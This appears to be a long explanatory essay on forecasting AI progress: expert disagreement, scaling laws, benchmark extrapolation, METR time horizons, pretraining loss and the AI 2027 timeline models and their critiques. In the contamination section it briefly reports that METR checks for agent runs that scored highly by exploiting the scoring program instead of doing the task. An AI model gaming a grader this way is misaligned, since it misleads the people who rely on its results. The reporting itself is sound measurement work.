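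Waiting for experts to agree can take decades. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, roughly eighty years before scientists reached anything like a consensus. Cotra thinks there may not be that much time with AI. METR's studies of AI programming tools show how hard it is to keep evidence current. Its trial of early-2025 tools found that they slowed programmers down, but when it tried to study late-2025 tools, the design broke down because participants left or changed which tasks they worked on to avoid doing their usual work without AI. Rapid change also settles some arguments, though. People once debated whether developers would build AI agents or let them run without a human approving each step, and developers now do both. Cotra sees a real chance that a scientific consensus strong enough to support technical standards will form in time.

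The two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest. Both want governments to rely on evidence that people can inspect, and both accept that the extinction estimates are speculative. They differ on how dangerous it is to wait, which depends partly on how fast AI will advance. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 has time to ask for nearly conclusive evidence before supporting a burdensome policy, but someone who expects it in 2030 doesn't, and will look for measures that are worth taking across the whole range of forecasts.

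### A checklist for a divided panel

- **Same question.** Confirm that the panelists are forecasting the same event, in the same format.
- **Own ranges.** Find out how unsure each expert is. If the survey gives only central forecasts, treat their spread as a minimum for the typical expert's error and as no limit at all on the error of the average.
- **Noise.** See whether the spread shrinks among people who know the current state of the technology.
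- **Better information.** Look for a reason to trust one side that doesn't depend on the disputed question, such as a relevant forecasting record or access to unreleased systems. Then check what that side gains from being believed.
- **Independence.** Count separate bodies of evidence instead of people. Twenty forecasts based on one chart are closer to one forecast than to twenty.
- **Shared error.** Ask what could make the whole panel wrong together, and widen the range to allow for it.
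- **Decision threshold.** Work out the probability at which the decision would change. If every credible forecast falls on the same side of it, the disagreement doesn't affect the choice. If they fall on both sides, keep the range and the models behind it in view.

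## Extrapolating a measured trend

One way around a divided panel is to go to the measurements. A forecaster can record how AI systems have improved on some measure and extend the trend, without asking any expert for a date. The work has six steps:

1. Choose a measure, preferably one on which today's best systems are far from the maximum.
2. Transform it so that steady progress looks like a straight line.
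3. Choose the window, meaning which past systems to include and how far back to go.
4. Fit a line or a curve.
5. Backtest it by hiding the latest results, forecasting them from the earlier ones and recording the errors.
6. State an interval wide enough for those errors, for other reasonable choices in the earlier steps, and for a change in the trend.

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI followed most of these steps for four measures. It fitted eight curves to the early data for each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It scored each curve's predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. On three measures (a general capability index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks), curves that allowed progress to speed up predicted better than a single straight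 line. The best predictions came from a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models.

Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate. A six-month test can barely distinguish curves that diverge only later. A straight line predicted best on the fourth measure, an unusual coding benchmark that allows five attempts and no outside tools. The three measures that sped up all rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models directly on such problems.

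### Scores that stop at 100%

A benchmark score can't pass 100%, so a straight line through rising scores eventually gives an impossible forecast. If the best system scores 20% one year and 50% the next, the line reaches 80% in the third year and 110% in the fourth. Forecasters usually fit a logistic curve instead:

*y* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*ax* + *b*)).

Here *y* is the score as a fraction, *x* is the date or another predictor, *a* sets how steeply the curve climbs and *b* sets where it starts. The same equation can be written as ln[*y*/(1 − *y*)] = *ax* + *b*, so the odds of a correct answer grow by a constant factor each year. In the example, the odds quadruple from 1:4 to 1:1. Two more years of the same growth give odds of 4:1 and then 16:1, or scores of 80% and 94%.

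The curve also runs from 0% to 100%, but many tests have a higher floor and a lower ceiling. Someone who guesses on a four-option test will score about 25%, and if 5% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect system will score about 95%. Epoch AI adjusts for this by dividing (score − guessing rate) by (maximum − guessing rate), so a raw score of 40% on a four-option test with a maximum of 100% becomes 20%. Without this adjustment, a forecaster may keep expecting gains that no system can make.

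### Scaling laws

Pretraining loss is the measure that developers can extrapolate most precisely. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability *p* it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for all *n* tokens in a text, the evaluator computes

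loss = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ.

A lower loss is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. Researchers also call this loss log-perplexity.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that loss falls as a power law in computing power, data and the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values inside the network. The pattern held over many orders of magnitude. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues re-estimated it in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), using the formula

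*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Researchers estimate *E*, *A*, *B*, α and β from past training runs. Training takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget can work out the best balance between a larger model and more data.

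If α is 0.3, multiplying the number of parameters by ten roughly halves the second term, because 10^−0.3 is about 0.5. A term that starts at 0.4 therefore falls by about 0.2 with the first tenfold increase, 0.1 with the second, and 0.05 with the third. If methods stay the same, steady exponential growth in computing power should make loss fall more and more slowly.

A scaling law doesn't include dates, so a forecaster who wants to predict one also needs to know how fast computing power is growing. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that the computing power used in large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about two and a half years. The forecaster also has to account for better training methods, which lower the loss for a given amount of computing power and so change the constants in the formula.

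### From loss to skills

OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss from much smaller models but could infer little about which skills would appear. Researchers disagree about how fundamental that problem is. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues described skills that small models lacked and larger ones had, with performance often jumping suddenly in between. If skills do appear this way, researchers can't foresee them by testing small models.

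Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps depend on how researchers score the answers. Suppose a problem has ten steps, a model's errors on them are independent, and it earns credit only if every step is right. If its accuracy on each step rises from 80% to 95%, the share of problems it solves rises from about 11% to about 60%.

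| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

A model's accuracy on each step of a task can improve steadily while its score for getting every step right stays near zero and then rises sharply. A forecaster who tracks partial credit would anticipate that rise.

This is good advice about measurement, but it solves less of the forecasting problem than the word "mirage" suggests. A user who needs the whole problem solved still sees a jump. Small errors in forecasting per-step accuracy also become large errors in forecasting the share of problems solved, which rises from about a third to three fifths when per-step accuracy rises from 90% to 95%. And the forecaster has to know how accuracy on that particular skill will change, whereas loss averages over everything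 in a body of text. Pimpale and colleagues report that David Owen (2024) found that computing power predicted average performance on a large collection of tasks but not performance on individual tasks.

Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect any training that happens afterward. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining loss was about the same. GPT-4o scored 127 on general capability, and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful answers.

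### From a release date to a benchmark score

Pimpale and colleagues tested whether a forecaster can predict benchmark scores from public information without using loss. They compared six methods, each starting from either a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. Two fitted a logistic curve directly from that input to the benchmark score. The other four fitted a straight line from the input to a general score, then a logistic curve from the general score to the benchmark score.

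They tried two general scores. One was the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. A model gains Elo points by beating highly rated opponents. The other score was PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark results that best accounts for the differences between models. Earlier work had found that PC-1 captures about 80% of the variance in scores.

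Pimpale and colleagues ran the backtest on 38 models and six benchmarks. They divided the models into four groups by release date and used each group to test a forecast built on the earlier groups. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error for the best models, in percentage points.

| Starting point | Direct | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
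| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Release date may have done well because it reflects both better methods and larger training runs. PC-1 had the smallest error, but it requires results on many benchmarks for each model, so Pimpale and colleagues used Elo for their real forecasts.

They made two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with automatic tests. One assumed a simple agent, meaning a model with a few basic tools and instructions, and the other assumed the best publicly known setup. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with their simple agent and 62% with the best public setup. For January 2026, they forecast 54% with a simple agent and 87% with the best public setup.

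Anthropic had announced a score of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the higher forecast was about six points too high, which is less than the method's typical error in the backtest. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative, since they had fitted almost all of them to models from before the shift to reasoning, but on this benchmark the error went the other way. Scoring the lower forecast properly would require running the same simple agent on the newer models.

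This approach loses precision quickly. They refitted the model to 10,000 random resamples of the data (bootstrapping) and recorded when each version reached a given score. For 90% on SWE-bench Verified, the central estimate with the best setup was March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. For RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research tasks, they had data for only eight models. The central estimate for matching the expert baseline was December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Some of their backtests covered periods as short as two months, so they offer little support for forecasts a year or more ahead.

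### How METR measures time horizons

Benchmark scores approach their maximum as models improve, and 80% on one benchmark has no obvious relation to 80% on another. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the time horizon, a measure that is expressed in human working time and has no maximum. LEAP's panelists have also forecast it.

METR gives skilled people the same tasks that it gives to AI agents and times them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes most of the tasks as software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with success criteria that a program can check. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

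P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)).

In this formula, *t* is the length of the task, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. If *h* is 60 minutes and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 12 minutes. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4:1, whose natural logarithm is 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by β gives about 2.3, which is the number of times 60 minutes must be halved to reach the 80% horizon.

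The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average over tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The uncertainty is large even for a single model. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. Only 31 of the revised suite's 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the other 26.

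### One record, several growth rates

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. If *d* is the doubling time and *h*₀ the horizon today, the horizon after *m* months is

*h* = *h*₀ × 2^(*m*/*d*).

The best public model in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. Over the 20 months to November 2026, a seven-month doubling time would lengthen that to about 7 hours (a factor of 2^(20/7)), and a four-month doubling time to about 32 hours (a factor of 2⁵).

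Both rates were defensible readings of METR's data. The next table starts from a one-hour time horizon in March 2025 and extends it 610 days, to November 2026, at each of the doubling times METR published in January 2026 for its original and revised task suites.

| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Horizon after 610 days | Doubling time, revised suite | Horizon after 610 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
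| Since 2019 | 196 days | 9 hours | 196 days | 9 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 13 hours | 131 days | 25 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 48 hours | 89 days | 116 hours |

With the revised suite, moving the start of the estimation window from 2019 to 2024 multiplies the forecast by 13. These calculations are not true backtests, because METR estimated the rates partly from models released after March 2025.

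A published confidence interval is calculated for one start date, so it leaves out the uncertainty from choosing that date. For the revised suite since 2023, METR gave a range of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time, which corresponds to a forecast of 14 to 52 hours in this example. The range accounts for the selection of tasks in the suite and chance variation in the runs. The forecasts for the other two windows, 9 hours and 116 hours, fall outside it because they use different start dates.

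*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's newer results on 20 November 2026. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. This appears to favor the faster rate, which projected 32 hours, over the slower one, which projected 7.

The one-hour and 27-hour figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite. METR needed new tasks because, as it was warning by May 2026, its existing suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Even the modest revision in January had lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4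 by 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%. If the new tasks are harder than old ones that take people the same amount of time, the 27-hour figure understates models' progress since March 2025.

The new figures are also inconsistent if treated as one series. Going from 1 hour to 27 in 20 months takes 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. A doubling time of 3.6 months would have produced 47 hours over the same period. The change from January's 89 days to November's 3.6 months (about 110 days) doesn't show that progress slowed either, because METR estimated the two doubling times from different tasks. The figures support a narrower conclusion, that the seven-month trend forecast was too low for late 2026, probably by a factor of about four or more.

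There had been some warning. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* noted that several leading models of 2025 reached their horizons one to three months ahead of the seven-month line. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra of METR described forecasting a median horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra went higher because recent progress looked faster. Then Claude Opus 4.6 came out with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, only two and a half months after a model at about five, and Cotra judged the forecast too low. On METR's new tasks, the best public model in November was at 27 hours, close to the original median. Whether Cotra's first forecast or the correction was better therefore depends on which task suite should count.

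### Why people choose different windows

Forecasters usually choose a window based on why they think progress sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January revision, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers had been raising their spending on reinforcement learning from a low base, and that once this training took up a sizable share of their computing power, it could grow only about as fast as the total. Someone who accepts this will treat the faster growth since 2024 as temporary and fit the longer record. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, so METR's November estimate does not show that the slowdown had begun.

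The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), made a related case from Epoch AI's general capability index. The rate of progress at the frontier roughly doubled in 2024, which nostalgebraist attributes to OpenAI's models, which took the lead. Anthropic's rate of progress did not change then, but it doubled in late 2025, and the company caught up. On this reading, each company got one speed-up when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, and there is no reason to expect another. Many people instead credit the later change to AI agents that help with AI development, an explanation that fits the same data but means the growth rate could keep rising.

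*How to game the METR plot* argues that the logistic formula almost guarantees the trend, because a new model that solves one more long task will land near the line. This is partly right. If a suite has about as many tasks between one and two hours as between two and four, each additional batch of solved tasks adds about one doubling, so the choice of tasks helps produce the exponential shape. But the formula doesn't determine how many months pass between batches, and the doubling time has changed substantially, which couldn't have happened if the method fixed it. The post also points out that developers train models for tasks like METR's. That objection is harder to answer, and it affects how far the trend applies elsewhere.

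METR tested other curves on the data up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It doesn't fit a logistic curve to the growth of the horizon because it has seen no slowdown, and without one, tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so the lack of a visible slowdown is weak evidence that none is coming.

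These choices matter more the further ahead a forecast reaches. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings from a horizon of 27 hours. The horizon would reach a month in September 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months, and in June 2028 if it doubled every seven. It would reach a year of work, about 2,000 hours, in autumn 2028 at the faster rate and summer 2030 at the slower one. Two forecasters who agree on every measurement to date but use these different doubling times would be about nine months apart on the first milestone and 21 months apart on the second.

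### The 2026 record of pretraining loss

Forecasters gained a second long data series in November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI had kept these figures secret for years. The loss was measured on a sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers should adopt loss as a shared measure of progress.

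GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported that an unreleased model had reached 0.732 (*OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發*, 2026). Reversing Raschka's formula shows that a loss of 0.99 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 37% for the correct next token, and a loss of 0.732 to about 48%.

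In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. Under a fixed scaling law, the decline should have slowed. OpenAI may have increased its computing power much faster than before, found better training methods, or put more code like its own into the training data. Raschka wanted to see the same chart with the computing power used for training on the horizontal axis, which would help separate the first explanation from the others.

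The forecast again depends on the period used to measure the trend. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Falling from 0.732 to 0.70 would take two and a half months at the 2026 rate and about 17 months at the earlier rate.

The steeper line may be unreliable. The chart has only 13 models, so each part of it rests on a few points. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. This would affect an average taken per token, but the change came well before the 2026 break and so can't explain it. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

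A bigger limitation is that the loss series would not have shown the progress that came from reinforcement learning and reasoning. Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Over the same period, the time horizon of OpenAI's models grew from a few minutes to several hours. A forecaster who watched only loss would have concluded in 2025 that progress had nearly stopped.

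Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that it does not reflect reinforcement learning. The two companies' figures are not directly comparable because loss depends on the test text and on how each company divides it into tokens. Loss is most useful for spotting a change within one company's models, alongside a measure of what the finished systems can do.

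### When the measure stops tracking the ability

A measured trend can continue after it has stopped describing the ability that the forecaster cares about. This is easiest to see with saturation, when a model solves nearly every task in a suite. The task length at which it would fail half the time then lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends on the assumed curve and a few hard tasks. Adding longer tasks postpones the problem but becomes increasingly expensive. If a horizon of 27 hours doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow about a hundredfold in two years, to more than a year of full-time work. To measure it as METR measured the early models, researchers would have to pay skilled people to spend over a year on each of many tasks.

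Contamination, the leak of test questions into training data, is harder to detect. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the problems on a benchmark but has memorized the answers to a fifth of them. It will score 68%, since it gets all of the memorized fifth and 60% of the rest. If each generation of models has seen more of the test than the last, the leak makes the trend steeper as well as raising the scores, and a backtest won't reveal it, because the hidden results have the same flaw. Questions written after a model's training provide a check. METR keeps many of its tasks private, and it also looks for runs in which an agent got a high score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task.

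Even an uncontaminated benchmark may represent real work badly. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed the automatic tests, because of poor code quality or broken conventions. If that fraction stays at a half, the benchmark overstates usable work by a factor of two but still gives the right growth rate. If models learn to pass tests faster than they learn to write acceptable code, the benchmark overstates the growth rate too.

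Data from inside the companies show how large the gap might be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how the company's agents performed in its own research. They finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. That would put their 50% horizon on this work at roughly two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's best figure. Results also varied widely by type of task. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

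Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the OpenAI data and similar figures from Google to argue that popular extrapolations badly overstate what AI can do. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's. Naam also finds that the internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated horizon did.

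The exact ratios are uncertain. Naam's benchmark figures are estimates converted from Epoch AI's capability scores, not METR measurements. The 80% standard is also very sensitive to impossible tasks, an objection that Naam discusses. If more than a fifth of the jobs in a company's records can't be done as written, no system can reach 80% on them. Four months is also a short period for measuring a growth rate. But METR's own work points in the same direction. Its agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. In the November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful.

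To predict when AI will be able to do real work, a forecaster therefore needs two trends, one for benchmark performance and one for the ratio between benchmark performance and performance on real work. The benchmark trend goes back to 2019, but the ratio has only a few months of data from two companies, so most of the forecast's uncertainty comes from the ratio.

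## Modelling AI research to reach a date

To estimate when AI might reach a milestone such as being able to take over a company's research, forecasters build a model of AI research. No benchmark measures this ability, and a trend line leaves out how progress would change once AI systems were doing the work that produces their successors. The model's inputs are computing power, human researchers and the work that AI systems contribute. A function converts these inputs into a rate of progress, and a threshold marks the point at which the capability counts as having arrived. Since nobody knows the right values for most of these quantities, the forecaster runs the model thousands of times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. If 30% of the runs reach the threshold by 2030, the forecast is a 30% chance that the capability arrives by then.

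### From inputs to a rate of progress

Many models measure progress in "effective compute", the computing power that goes into training multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. If a new method gets the same result from a tenth of the computing power, effective compute grows tenfold without any new chips.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled a company's overall rate of progress. Computing power is still growing at its old rate, so software has to supply all the extra speed. If each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, software must now contribute three units to raise the total from two to four, so it has to improve three times as fast. If software used to contribute two-thirds of the growth, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to 3 times.

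Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor (*L*) and computing power for experiments (*K*) matter equally, and combines them in a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard tool in economics:

rate of software progress ∝ *L*^0.5 × *K*^0.5.

If *K* stays the same, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labor. Cotra allows for a software speed-up of only two to three times, which requires four to nine times the labor. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra's final guess is about ten times the labor, as if each researcher did ten days' work every day. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12, though programmers in METR's early-2025 trial were wrong about whether AI was helping them.

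The result depends heavily on the exponent. If the exponents were 0.3 for labor and 0.7 for computing power, tripling the rate would take 39 times the labor. The form of the function matters too, because in a Cobb-Douglas function enough labor can make up for any shortage of computing power. In an analysis of Anthropic's speed-up, Kwa considers a strict bottleneck instead. If researchers spend half their time coding and AI makes coding instantaneous, they can at most double their output.

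### Where to put the threshold

Early forecasters used the human brain to estimate how much computing power AGI would need, according to a history in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). In 1988 Hans Moravec estimated how many operations the brain performs per second and predicted AGI in 2010. In 1999 he revised the date to 2040. In a 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra instead estimated how much computing power it would take to train something like a brain. Cotra combined this with a forecast of software progress and reached a median date of 2050.

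Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model also uses a threshold of this kind but adds a feedback loop. It divides AI research into many tasks and estimates how much more effective compute AI needs to automate all of them than to automate 20%. As AI automates more tasks, research speeds up, so AI can automate the remaining tasks sooner. Davidson's settings gave a median date of 2040 for AGI. Computing power and software have since improved faster than Davidson assumed, and entering the newer figures moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

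Newer models take the threshold from benchmarks, mainly METR's time horizon, so it rests on a guess about tasks rather than about brains. In the original AI 2027 model, a superhuman coder is an AI that does the coding side of AI research far faster and more cheaply than people. Eli Lifland judged that this would require an 80% time horizon of ten years, while a co-author chose six weeks.

### Growth that reaches infinity

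The AI Futures Project, a research group that includes Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027 in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, and the group built a timeline model to support it. None of its authors had 2027 as a median date, but they argued that it was plausible.

The simpler of the model's two methods extended METR's trend to the threshold. The authors gave about a 40% chance to ordinary exponential growth and another 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The difference sounds small. But if the first doubling takes 4 months, the next takes 3.6, the next 3.24, and so on, and the time needed for *n* doublings is

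4 + 4(0.9) + 4(0.9)² + … + 4(0.9)^(*n*−1) = 40(1 − 0.9^*n*) months.

As *n* grows, 0.9^*n* shrinks toward zero, so the total never passes 40 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into that time. If every doubling took four months, the total would be 4*n* months, which has no limit.

| Months from the start | Growth with constant doublings | Growth if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
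| 12 | 8 times | 10 times |
| 24 | 64 times | 415 times |
| 36 | 512 times | 3.8 million times |
| 39 | 861 times | 35 billion times |
| 40 | 1,024 times | No finite value |

On the accelerating curve, the choice of threshold makes little difference to the date. From a horizon of 15 minutes, the curve reaches six weeks of work after 26 months and ten years of work after 33, while constant doublings take about 40 and 65 months. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) points out that the starting point also makes little difference. With AI 2027's first doubling of 4.5 months, the curve would go from a horizon of one nanosecond to one of a trillion years before the end of 2029.

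Past data can't easily show which curve is right. Suppose a time horizon has doubled five times in the past 28 months. The doublings may have sped up, taking 6.8, 6.1, 5.5, 4.9 and 4.4 months, or each may have taken about 5.5 months. If the curves for these two histories start and end at the same points, they never differ by more than about 25% in between, which is far less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for a single model such as Claude Opus 4.5. Yet if both patterns continue for another 40 months, the first curve will reach infinity, while the second will grow about 150-fold.

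titotal showed the same thing with METR's 11 real data points. Two accelerating curves with three adjustable parameters each fitted almost equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

The choice between curves therefore has to rest on arguments about how AI develops. AI 2027 suggested that once an AI can do a week-long task, a year-long one may not require many new skills. titotal replied that language models learn from examples, and there are far more tutorials and worked examples for short tasks than for long ones. AI 2027 also raised, without fully endorsing it, the idea that an AI better than people at tasks of every length should have an infinite horizon. But METR scores absolute success, and even a superhuman system could fail more often as tasks get longer, so its horizon could still be finite.

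The code had other problems. It treated the 15-minute starting horizon and the 10% figure as certain, so the spread of simulated dates left out two important unknowns. It also applied an extra speed-up for AI's help with research to every curve, including the "exponential" one. When titotal ran this speed-up backward, it implied that progress had become more than 60% faster since 2022. The author whose settings titotal used thought AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%.

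The authors preferred their other method, which began with the date when AI would master RE-Bench, the test of machine-learning research tasks. They fitted a logistic curve to the scores, but the simulation used dates that each author chose by judgment. Lifland said the fit had informed those choices. Removing the research speed-ups made Lifland's median under this method four years later.

titotal offered no rival forecast, on the ground that it would probably be shaky too, but drew six curves that a forecaster could defend by choosing which data to trust. The curves put superhuman coders anywhere from within a year to about 2035, or never. In reply, Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty and promised corrections, but they maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They also challenged critics to build something better.

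### The rebuilt model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model with one that follows AI research through three stages. The first ends with an "automated coder", which can replace a company's entire coding staff. The new model still relies on the METR trend, but growth can slow if chips, money or recruits run short, and speed up as AI helps with research.

The second stage ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", which makes all the human researchers obsolete. Beyond coding, it needs research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. A laboratory with unlimited coders would still have limited computing power for experiments, so it would gain most by choosing better experiments. The third stage, from there to superintelligence, takes months in some simulations, while in others progress stalls until more computing power arrives.

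The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, mostly because the group had changed how it modelled AI's contribution to research. That change moved the forecast more than all the new evidence since April did.

But *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that Kokotajlo now thought the time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Another was that Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, had cut the horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, purely as a matter of judgment. At a constant four-month doubling time, that cut alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

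By August the group had doubts about using time horizons at all. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They now preferred coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. They extrapolated the uplift minus one, which is zero when AI gives no help. If engineers now work 1.5 times as fast with AI, that quantity is 0.5, and doubling it three times brings their speed to 2, 3 and then 5 times.

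### The November 2026 update

Outsiders had little direct evidence of AI's effect on the pace of AI research before METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks on the question, with access to internal performance data, computing budgets, staff surveys and about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

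*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a plausible speed-up of roughly 1.3 to 3 times over a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025. Before the assessment, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Lifland and colleagues took the assessment to mean that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, or about 80% of a doubling (2^0.8). Three months earlier, they had put the chance of a figure that high by November below 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model. The 1.7 figure put AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, although Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that overall progress was behind it.

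Kokotajlo had expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, putting a 50% chance on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Now all of them thought one would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They estimated the date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
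| Extend the labor uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing uplift from each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
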